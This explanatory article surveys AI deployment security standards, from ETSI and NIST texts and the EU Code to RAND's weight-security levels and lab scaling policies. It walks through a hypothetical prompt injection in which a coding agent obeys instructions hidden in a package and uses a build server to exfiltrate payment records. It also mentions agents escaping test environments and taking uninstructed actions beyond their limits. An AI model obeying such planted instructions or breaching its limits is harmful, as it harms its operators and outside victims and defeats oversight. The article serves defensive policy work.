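# Security standards for deploying powerful AI systems, and the methods used to set them

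## What a security standard for AI deployment has to cover

A security standard for AI deployment is a shared, written set of requirements that a developer must meet before releasing a powerful AI system, and a way to check whether the developer has met them. Nobody has yet produced one that developers, governments and outside evaluators all accept. Their efforts centre on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and on agents, which are models with tools and software that let them act over many steps towards a goal. Computer attacks are the main worry, because finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or to break in.

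### Guidelines, frameworks, standards and certificates

Most of the vocabulary is older than AI. A guideline is advice, which an organisation may follow, adapt or ignore. A framework is a scheme for organising a whole subject. The best known in computer security is the Cybersecurity Framework of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sorts a security programme under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It has no pass mark, and firms use it to find gaps in what they do.

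*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, quotes the international definition of a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus and that provides "rules, guidelines, or characteristics" for repeated use. Under that definition, even a guideline can be a standard if the right body approves it. For a decision about releasing a model, it is more useful to limit the term to requirements that a checker can find met or unmet.

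Conformity assessment is the process of checking whether a product meets a standard's requirements. It involves gathering evidence by testing the product, inspecting it or auditing records, then reviewing that evidence, deciding whether the product meets the requirements and, if it does, issuing a statement of conformity. The statement is called a supplier's declaration if the maker issues it and a certificate if an independent body does. Two further steps make the statement more trustworthy. Surveillance repeats some of the checks later, and in accreditation another body assesses the competence of the checkers.

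A bank that is thinking of hiring a payroll firm might ask for evidence that its staff's salary data will be safe, in the form of a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. To get one, the firm defines which part of its business the certificate will cover, lists the risks there, decides how to handle each one and documents all of this. It must meet all the core requirements, Clauses 4 to 10, to claim conformity (ISO/IEC, 2022). The firm can use a companion text, ISO/IEC 27002, to help choose its protective measures; ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* describes it as a guidance document. An auditor from a certification body then compares the paperwork with what people at the firm do. One such body, NSF, describes a three-year cycle with an audit every year in *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System*. ISO, which publishes the standard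 jointly with its electrical counterpart, the IEC, does not issue certificates itself.

The bank learns from the certificate that the firm has a working system for finding and treating its risks. It learns less about individual security controls. Certified organisations must check their own plans against the standard's annex of controls, but according to ISO27001security's *Topic-specific policies*, they may leave out listed controls if they decide that their risks call for other measures. The certificate also covers only the parts of the business that the firm chose to include.

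Carnahan and Phelps also distinguish design standards from performance standards, which matters a good deal for AI. A design standard for a water pipe specifies the gauge of the copper and the diameter. A performance standard specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test method, and lets the manufacturer choose the material. Carnahan and Phelps recommend performance standards where possible, because design standards get in the way of better products.

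AI security has both design requirements and performance requirements. "Route the agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway" is a design requirement, and an inspector can confirm it without knowing much about AI. "The agent must not help a customer break into a hospital" is a performance requirement and is much closer to what people care about. But a performance requirement also needs a test method, and AI evaluators have nothing as dependable as the pressure gauge used to test pipes.

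### Four objects of assessment

A standard can also be sound but cover the wrong part of a system. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element can't provide confidence that the pot is electrically safe. An AI system has at least four parts that a standard must cover for the same reason.

A security standard has to cover the model's capability. An evaluator gives the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it, and records how far it gets. The result depends partly on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to get the model's best performance, so a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the evaluator didn't try hard enough.

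Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from misusing or hijacking a deployed model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or running a classifier, a second program that screens requests and answers. A model with dangerous abilities may still be fit for release if its safeguards work. To find out whether they do, testers have to attack the whole system as customers will receive it, which is different from measuring the model alone.

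A standard also has to cover how well the organisation protects its computers, its staff accounts and above all the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model without the company's classifiers and retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests.

The last object is the testing environment, which is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the product. To find the limit of a model's hacking ability, evaluators often switch off its safeguards, give it attack tools and tell it to break into something. The model is then at its most dangerous, and only containment (the measures that keep an agent's actions inside the environment meant for it) prevents it from reaching other people's computers. In 2026, agents under test got out of their environments and reached the systems of real organisations.

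These four depend on one another, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Strong safeguards offer little protection once the weights have leaked. The capability result determines how strict the other three need to be. A company whose model cannot break into a poorly defended network has less need for an elaborate classifier or tight security around the weights than one whose model can. A certificate like the payroll firm's covers the organisation, and could also cover the test environment if its scope were drawn to include it. The bank would still not know what a model can do or whether its refusals hold.

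### Where ordinary software security falls short

Much of ordinary security carries over to AI deployment. In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. Many of the measures would be familiar to any network administrator, such as giving each system only the access it needs, restricting its network connections to an approved list, and rehearsing for emergencies. The agencies nonetheless hold that agents call for something beyond established practice, because agents are nondeterministic and can act autonomously.

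Nondeterminism means that the same request can produce different behaviour on different runs, so a test can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one session out of 1,000. A tester who watches 100 sessions has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905), and needs about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of catching the behaviour at least once. A service with 100,000 sessions a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. As a rule of thumb, after *n* sessions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that test sessions resemble real ones, whereas an attacker searches for inputs that cause failures.

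Another difficulty is that developers do not program a model's abilities directly. They train the model, and then they and others find out what it can do. They keep finding out after release, because better tools or a better way of prompting can reveal abilities in an unchanged model that earlier testers missed. A capability result may therefore be out of date within six months even if the model's weights are the same, whereas a pipe that passes a pressure test will still withstand that pressure unless it corrodes. A standard for AI therefore has to rely far more on surveillance after certification, which is only a supplement in most certification schemes.

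Finally, an agent can itself be the source of an attack. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator set. They point out that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system is the target. The breach need not involve hacking, and their examples include unauthorised payments and movement of physical machinery. They also advise developers to build controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

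NIST has begun to split its general guidance in the same way. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a plan to update NIST's main incident-response publication, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The reason for the split is that a technically secure system can still do harm, even if no one has broken into it.

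### The organisations involved

The laboratories, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, build the models, run most of the tests and decide when to release.

The US government tests AI systems through a centre within NIST. The centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and since October 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, Fox Business). The order defines "super intelligence" as what US law already calls artificial intelligence (definition reproduced in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*), so an "SI agent" in a federal document is an AI agent and need not be superhuman. The centre's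 tasks include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before and after deployment.

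The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body set up in 2023, tests frontier models before release under access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Outside evaluators include Irregular, a company that runs models through simulated attacks, and METR, a non-profit research group that measures the length and difficulty of tasks AI agents can complete on their own. SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) noted that OpenAI cites Irregular's evaluations and that Anthropic and the UK government use its SOLVE framework. An industry body to write standards is still being planned.

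### A coding agent awaiting release

Suppose a company wants to release a coding agent. A customer types "find out why the payments page crashes and fix it", and the agent reads the customer's files, runs commands, searches the internet, installs software packages and changes the code. It works with the customer's passwords and permissions, often for an hour or more with nobody watching.

An agent can cause harm in three ways. A criminal customer can ask it to break into someone else's network. An outsider can hide instructions in a web page or software package, which the agent reads and obeys (prompt injection). Or the agent can exceed its task without anyone misleading it, for instance by using a password it found to get past an obstacle. NIST, NSA and CISA define only the last of these as a control incident, because they count actions that result from prompt injection as instructed. A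 company that followed only the ten practices would have done little about the criminal customer.

As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them, the practices call for a structured risk assessment before deployment, and the company's leadership has to be satisfied before work starts. For the coding agent, an assessor would want answers to questions like these.

| Question | Object | Evidence that bears on it |
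|---|---|---|
| With its safeguards off, how far could the agent get in an attack on a network? | Capability | Capability tests on single tasks; attacks on simulated networks |
| Does anything stop a customer who disguises an attack as routine maintenance? | Safeguards | Attacks by testers on the finished product |
| Can text hidden in a web page or package take control of the agent? | Safeguards | Attacks by testers on the finished product |
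| Does the agent keep to its task when nobody is misleading it? | Capability and safeguards | Long runs in simulated networks; records of real incidents |
| Who would want to steal the weights, and what could they bring to bear? | Organisation | A threat model: who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what the company is defending |
| Who can reach the weights, what do the logs record, and who can halt a session? | Organisation | Written controls; an audit of whether staff follow them |
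| Could the agent have got out while the company was testing it? | Test environment | Inspection of the containment and attacks on it; records of real incidents |
| Has anyone without a stake in the release confirmed the answers? | All four | Independent audit |

The question of whether the agent keeps to its task fits the scheme badly, because it concerns the agent's tendencies, which are not quite abilities or safeguards. Rare lapses can also take a long time to appear in testing.

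The owners of systems that a runaway agent reaches are among the people with the most at stake, but they aren't represented within the company either. Parnes (2026), a co-founder of a security firm, complains in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the ten practices leave these victims exposed. His firm has an interest in the matter, but his point applies to the coding agent, since logs that satisfy the company may be of little use to an outsider trying to work out what happened to their systems.

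A standard also has to cover who attests that a system conforms to it. Laboratories already publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. These resemble a supplier's declaration of conformity, except that there is no agreed standard to conform to. Carnahan and Phelps say that such declarations generally suit cases where a failure would do little harm, where penalties are adequate, or where someone can take a faulty product off the market. A company can switch off a coding agent that runs on its own servers, which is a kind of recall, but it can't recall stolen weights or undo a break-in that the agent has already carried out.

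## Written controls: what the published guidance requires and what compliance shows

Policies, inventories, risk assessments and logs that match a published list of security controls are the easiest evidence for a company to produce about its coding agent. A control is any measure that reduces a security risk, from a rule about who may hold a password to a filter on network traffic. Several organisations have drawn up such lists for AI since 2023. Some are still drafts, and others are worded so loosely that it is hard to see how a company could fail to meet them.

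### From advice in 2023 to the texts now in force

In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US cyber agency CISA published joint guidelines on developing AI systems securely. The guidelines were advice, mainly for firms that build products on hosted models or access a model through an external interface. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then developed its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) with the NCSC. Compliance is voluntary, as the law firm Hunton notes in *UK publishes AI cyber security code of practice and implementation guide*.

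DSIT then took the Code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI issued a technical specification based on it in April 2025 and adopted a European Standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. DSIT had promised to update its Code to match, but as of May 2026 it listed no revision.

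The American texts are at an earlier stage. NIST is applying its Cybersecurity Framework to AI in a document it first called the Cyber AI Profile. The preliminary draft, released in December 2025 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), covers the security of AI systems themselves, the use of AI in cyber defence, and defence against attackers who use AI. NIST planned a fuller draft for 2026, but in the autumn of that year its web page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

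NIST's other project would suit the coding agent better. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, including one for single agents, one for groups of agents and one for AI developers. Each overlay is a selection from SP 800-53, NIST's large general catalogue of security controls, adapted to one kind of system. According to Digital Health Insights, the single-agent overlay would cover coding assistants. But NIST has listed an outline only for the overlay on predictive AI, the kind of system that scores loan applications. That outline dates from January 2026.

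ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, much as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. *General controls*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists it among useful standards for an AI security programme. In ISMS.online's *How a New Code of Practice Could Help Mitigate AI Risk*, David Cockcroft of the certification body ISOQAR claims that it fits the UK Code best. Certification bodies earn money from such standards, so his view is not neutral. A 42001 certificate would also have the same limitation as the payroll firm's certificate, since a well-managed company can still release an agent that a stranger can hijack.

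The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes an AI Controls Matrix that divides duties by role. Its *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* and *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers* both include a control that calls for independent assessments at least once a year. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers of the largest models can do to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

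| Text | Scope | Requirements | How anyone checks | Frontier models and agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI standard | Any AI model or system meant for deployment, from design to disposal | 72 provisions under 13 principles; 49 contain a requirement and 23 are only recommendations | A companion specification for assessment, still in development in January 2026 | The provisions name neither, though the general wording applies to both |
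| NIST overlays | Five proposed uses of AI | Selections from NIST's general catalogue | No finished overlay to check against | Overlays proposed for agents and for developers |
| Cloud Security Alliance matrix | Model providers, other AI providers and customers | Controls, with guidance for each role | Independent assessment at least annually | Separate guidance for model providers |
| EU Code, by Samwald and colleagues | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Ten commitments, one of them on security | Supervision by the EU's AI Office | Written for frontier models |

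### How binding the ETSI provisions are

ETSI (2025) advertised its specification as 13 principles that expand into 72 trackable items, and the European Standard has the same number. In these documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a company can claim conformity without following any of the recommendations. Some of the recommendations matter more than the requirements next to them. A company that runs an AI system must log what the system and its users do, but reading the logs to look for breaches is only recommended. Developers must test a model before release, but using independent testers is only recommended. Helping outsiders affected by an incident is also only a recommendation, which was the complaint about the American practices of October 2026.

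Other provisions are compulsory but let the company decide the level of protection. Developers must give confidential model weights "proportionate protections". Operators must choose controls that fit their own "corporate risk tolerance", taking into account cost and other considerations. A start-up with a high tolerance for risk and a bank with a low one could both conform with very different defences.

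None of the 72 provisions in ETSI's standard mentions prompt injection by name, even though the standard's introduction lists it among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the British technology trade association techUK, also presents it as one of the threats the standard tackles. The provision on threat modelling gives examples of attacks that a company should consider, but they are data poisoning (planting bad examples in the training data) and two ways of extracting private information from a model, all of which were well known before anyone sold coding agents.

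ETSI has been adding to the standard. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026) describes a security baseline for the machines that train and run models, which is relevant to preventing the theft of weights. ETSI has also announced a report that applies the standard to generative AI. The announced topics are deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, and don't include agents that run commands on a customer's network.

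### The security commitments in the EU Code

The EU Code comes closer to what a frontier developer needs, because it starts with who might attack. The sixth of the ten commitments in its Safety and Security chapter covers security. A signatory agrees to protect its models, and the buildings and machines that hold them, well enough that the remaining risk from theft or unauthorised access is acceptable. This duty lasts until the company deletes or publishes the weights. It doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain nothing by stealing it.

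The company first writes down a security goal, which names the attackers its defences are meant to withstand. These must include both outsiders who do not work for a state and insiders. It then adopts measures to meet the goal. Samwald and colleagues list such measures, including a register of every device that holds the weights, background checks on staff, barriers against a model copying itself out, and red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's defences with its permission. A company may replace many of these measures with others that achieve the same objective.

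A security goal that names the expected attackers is a clear improvement on "proportionate protections". If the goal names a criminal gang with stolen staff passwords, an assessor can ask whether such a gang would get in. The weakness is that, above the minimum, each company decides which attackers to expect, whereas RAND's security levels use the same series of increasingly capable attackers for every company.

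The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to secure them whether or not they sign it. Signing gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than the alternatives, according to the law firm AKD in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that doesn't sign can demonstrate compliance by other means. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that enforcement begins on 2 August 2026 and that signatories must keep detailed records of their risk management for at least ten years.

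So a regulator can now act against a frontier developer whose security is inadequate, which none of the other texts provides for. But a signature shows only that a company has accepted the commitments, and the AI Office still has to check whether the company has kept them.

Much of what that person receives will be documents. METR (2025) has published a sample framework for companies preparing to follow the Code, with example language and placeholders to fill in. It has one heading for security mitigations and another for their effectiveness. A company can fill in the first from its own plans, but to fill in the second usefully, it needs results from people who have tried to get past the mitigations.

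### One requirement, from wording to evidence

One of the ETSI provisions that matters most for the coding agent is 5.1.2-6, which applies where an AI system interacts with other systems or data. It requires developers and operators to ensure that the system's permissions are "only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed".

Suppose the customer is an online shop whose payments page keeps crashing. ETSI calls the company that makes the agent a developer and the shop, which deploys the agent on its own network, a system operator, and the provision binds both.

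In a guide to the provisions, ETSI explains that this one is there because agents choose their own actions, nobody can fully predict what they will do, and an attacker can coerce them. ETSI recommends that the risk assessment cover every state the model might be in, including ones its designers did not expect. For a simpler case, a chatbot connected to outside services, it suggests listing all the connections with their permissions, asking a security specialist what harm they could do, and working out what would happen if the system used the connections in the wrong order.

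The shop follows this advice and lists the agent's permissions. The agent may read the source code, because it has to find the fault. It may write to a separate branch, a working copy of the code that a person reviews before anything reaches the live site. It may also download packages from an approved source. It has no access to the customer payments database. A specialist goes through the list, writes a page on what could go wrong with each entry and signs it.

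ETSI's provision doesn't specify what evidence an auditor should collect, but the auditor's job here is fairly straightforward. She would read the list and the assessment, and check that the specialist signed before the agent started work. She would then export the agent's actual settings from the shop's systems and compare them with the list, because permissions tend to accumulate when people are in a hurry. She might check the logs of 20 sessions for any use of an access right that isn't on the list. If she is thorough, she will also log in with the agent's credentials to check that she can't open the payments database.

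If everything matches, the shop has met the requirement and is safer, because an attacker who takes over the agent can't simply tell it to read out the customers' card details.

### How an attacker could still succeed

The shop also has a build server, which runs tests automatically whenever anyone adds code to any branch. The tests need realistic data, so years ago an engineer gave the server a password to the payments database.

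An attacker publishes a software package with instructions hidden in its documentation. The agent finds the package while looking for a fix and follows the instructions. It writes a new test into its branch, which it is allowed to do. The build server runs the test before anyone has looked at the branch, and the test copies the payment records to the attacker's machine.

Every document in the auditor's file is still accurate. The agent needed each permission on the list, and it never had access to the database. The password was missing from the list because it belonged to the build server. A sharp specialist might have spotted the route, and ETSI's suggestion about connections used in the wrong order is a hint toward it. But the auditor can confirm that an assessment exists much more easily than she can tell whether it covers every route, and an attacker needs only one that it misses.

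Another ETSI provision does seem to cover the theft. It requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". This is a performance requirement, but it doesn't specify the strength of the attacker, the number of attempts the system must survive, or a test method. An auditor therefore has no figure on which to fail the shop, and in practice she will probably ask for the design documents.

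Logging is compulsory, so the shop's logs may well contain a record of the theft. But reviewing the logs promptly is only recommended, so staff might not read them in time.

### What compliance is worth

The most obvious advantage of checklists is their low cost. ETSI's guide works through each provision for four kinds of organisation, including a small group that publishes an open model. If that group's suppliers can't document their compliance, the guide has the group review whatever documentation they do publish and record the findings in a wiki page. A team of five can do that in an afternoon, but it can't hire people to attack its systems for a month. Firms also have some freedom in how they comply, because the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, on which the ETSI guide builds, allows solutions other than its own examples. Numbered provisions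 also make suppliers easier to compare, because a buyer can ask each of them the same 49 questions.

Basic measures also stop basic attacks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes an earlier ETSI baseline meant to protect internet-connected household devices against elementary attacks on weak designs, such as easily guessed passwords. ETSI published a test method alongside it, and Germany's federal security office said that the method made results comparable. The precedent is encouraging, but household devices were easier to test. A tester can try the ten most common passwords on a camera and record whether any of them work, but there is no equally short list of hidden instructions to try on an agent, because an attacker can always write a new one.

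The objection to checklists is that they record what a company has done, not whether an attacker would get in. For example, companies must carry out due diligence on outside providers, and the ETSI guide suggests that a firm building a chatbot ask the model's provider for evidence that it complies. The firm then adds the provider's documents to its own file, and its customers add the firm's file to theirs. The provider, the firm and its customers could all complete their checks without any of them trying to break in.

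Jacobs and Kuch, who are close to the accreditation system, make a similar criticism in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They question whether several of the Act's procedures are suitable for assessing AI systems at all. They argue that the Act borrows its procedures from older product laws and so fails to take proper account of risks specific to AI. Their argument applies only partly to frontier models, which come under different rules from the high-risk systems they discuss, such as AI in regulated products. In both cases, the procedures were designed for products whose behaviour is easier to specify.

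Better record-keeping would fix some of this. In January 2026, ETSI published a specification for collecting audit evidence continuously, so that companies need not rely on a yearly visit. Such a system could detect if the shop gave the agent a new permission the day after the audit. It would reveal the route through the build server only if the evidence included attempted break-ins.

A catalogue can require adversarial testing as easily as it can require an inventory. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance on annual assessments includes such testing "where applicable", and the EU Code lists red-teaming among its measures. A catalogue could also require that outsiders attack the agent for two weeks, with a report on how far they got. The objection is therefore strongest against catalogues that accept documents as sufficient evidence. The ETSI standard comes close to this by making independent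 testers optional.

It is hard to establish empirically whether firms that comply resist attack better. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the measures in the Code's third draft with what leading AI companies had already committed to or adopted. That comparison helps to show whether the Code's demands are realistic, but it doesn't test how well any of the measures work.

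A direct study would have to compare firms that comply with firms that don't. Counting breaches in each group would mislead, because careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate, which makes the certificate look more effective than it is. The count would also be biased in the other direction, because a firm with good logs discovers break-ins that a careless firm misses. It would be fairer to have the same testers attack the same firms for a fixed amount of time, before and after the firms adopted the controls, and record how far the testers got.

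An assessor learns more from a failure to comply than from compliance. If the shop can't produce a list of its agent's permissions, it has almost certainly not limited them, and there is little point in paying skilled attackers to confirm it. If it can produce the list, the assessor has ruled out the crudest failures but still doesn't know about the build server. It therefore makes sense to require written controls before more expensive tests begin, but not to release an agent on the basis of those controls alone.

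## Threat models and security levels: setting requirements by expert judgement

A requirement to "withstand attack" can't be tested unless it specifies which attackers a company must withstand. To specify them, a security team builds a threat model: it lists what needs protecting, ranks the possible attackers by their resources, lists the ways they could get in, and chooses measures that should stop attackers up to a given rank.

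An attacker could steal the weights of the model behind the coding agent through an engineer who has permission to copy the file. A lone hacker might get her password with a fake login page, but requiring her to plug in a hardware key would prevent that. A criminal gang could bribe her. The key wouldn't help then, but a rule that two people must approve every copy would. A foreign intelligence service might recruit both people or tamper with the software that records the approvals. To stop it, the company needs machines that can't send out a file that large, no matter who approves it.

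Each step up in security costs more and slows engineers down more. Before anyone can say which measures a company needs, they have to decide which attackers it should be able to stop.

### RAND's five levels

The ranking most people use comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed experts. According to a summary from Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, they identified 38 routes to the weights and estimated how feasible each would be for different kinds of attacker. There were five kinds of attacker, so this required 190 judgements.

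*Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, sorts the attack routes into nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorised code through an unpatched flaw or logging in with stolen credentials. Others involve burglary, bribery or tampering with equipment before it reaches the company. A few are specific to AI, such as asking a model so many questions that an attacker can train a copy on its answers.

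Nevo and colleagues then defined five security levels, each matched to a rank of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate limit of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
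| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

They also proposed a benchmark for each level, a set of measures they thought would roughly achieve that level. Under the SL3 benchmark, a company keeps all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, limits the number of people who can reach them, runs a programme to detect disloyal staff, and hires skilled outsiders to attack its defences. Under the SL5 benchmark, staff work with the weights only on completely isolated networks, and the company physically limits how much data can leave.

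Those limits work because the file is so large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that frontier weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or read them out over the phone. A one-megabit-per-second link would take about 93 days to move one terabyte, but it can still carry roughly 125,000 characters of text every second. A popular service needs a much faster link, which would also let a thief copy the weights faster.

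Nevo and colleagues did not think any company could reach SL5 in 2024, and expected that doing so would require help from national security agencies. They defined SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers.

### From a scale to draft standards

The SL5 Task Force has gone furthest in turning the scale into requirements. This non-profit project, founded in March 2025, brings together government specialists, data-centre operators and security engineers from the laboratories. In May 2025 its co-lead described it as a group of around 40 people who wanted American laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). It now has a 100-person technical track and a target of 2028 or 2029.

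The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, with 43 controls in ten families. Most of the controls concern buildings, hardware and staff, because those take years to arrange. For example, a company can't move a finished data centre away from a public road, whereas it can change its password rules in a week.

The list of assets to protect has also grown. The task force's list includes model weights, research code, the inputs that an attacker could use to poison a model, and the outputs that could help to copy one. RAND has extended its own method to algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training work better. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 routes by which attackers could obtain them and defines another five security levels. Insights are harder to protect than weights because an insight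 can leak in a short conversation or from a glance at a screen.

Official bodies are starting to use this work. They had few alternatives, since IAPS found no security standard specific to AI data centres. In July 2026, a NIST workshop included talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3, and a data-centre framework from CAISI. NIST had also drafted an analysis of data-centre threats and gaps, which *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) says offers basic recommendations.

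### How the laboratories link capability to security

Frontier laboratories have adopted rules that require a model's security to reach a certain standard once the model has a certain capability. That level of capability is called a capability threshold, and evaluators test whether a model has reached it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies in December 2025, of which nine set capability thresholds and eleven covered the security of weights.

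Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale most directly. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the version METR compared, recommends a RAND level for most thresholds. It recommends SL2 for a model that gives substantial help with severe cyberattacks and SL4 for one that could automate AI research.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two thresholds, High and Critical, instead of RAND levels. A model rated High significantly increases an existing danger. OpenAI must have "appropriate security controls" in place while it develops such a model, and effective safeguards before it releases it. A model rated Critical creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must also have the safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. These development requirements address a weakness in rules tied to deployment, because thieves can steal an unreleased model too. But an assessor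 can't determine from the word "appropriate" which attackers the controls must stop.

Anthropic has changed its approach the most. The first version of its policy, in 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out the measures needed at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put these measures in place in time. Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 included requiring two people to approve access to the model weights, planting fake weight files to expose intruders, and sweeping its offices for listening devices.

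Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard and RAND's SL3 cover different attackers, despite their similar names. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers ASL-3 must protect against, while RAND's definition of SL3 includes insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people getting help with biological or chemical weapons, and that they were more likely to get it by tricking the released model than from a stolen copy. That makes sense for a danger that depends on many users, but it works less well for hacking, where one gang with one copy could do a lot of damage.

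Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the earlier pause commitment. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It uses the RAND scale only in the industry recommendations. There, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic does not commit to meeting those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers pause and others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, reported the February change as a response to competition.

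The rewritten policy keeps some conditional duties. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

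The new policy had its first serious test in November 2026, when Anthropic announced in a filing before its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic made this determination "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card judging, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go. The Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its policy (*AI advances trigger new safety fears on eve of market debut*, 2026).

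Under the policy, Anthropic's own plan at this threshold includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, tests of its models' tendencies, and risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outsider. It had already completed one part, an automated system for finding ways past its safeguards, in October (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026)). The policy's most consequential threshold has now been met, but because SL4 is still only a recommendation, Anthropic does not have to show that it could stop a state agency from stealing its weights.

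### A model that crosses a cyber threshold

Suppose testers find that the model behind the coding agent can break into a reasonably well-defended corporate network without human help. The company now has to decide which attackers its own security must withstand.

A threat model would start with what a thief could gain. A ransomware gang that stole the weights could remove the model's refusals and attack hundreds of firms at once. A few large ransoms would pay back $1 million, the budget RAND assumes for its third rank of attacker. The gang would therefore have good reason to spend that much on the theft, so SL3 looks like the minimum security level.

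Whether a model needs SL4 is harder to judge. A state with many skilled hackers gains little from a model that only matches them, but it gains a lot from one that finds flaws they miss or lets them attack far more targets.

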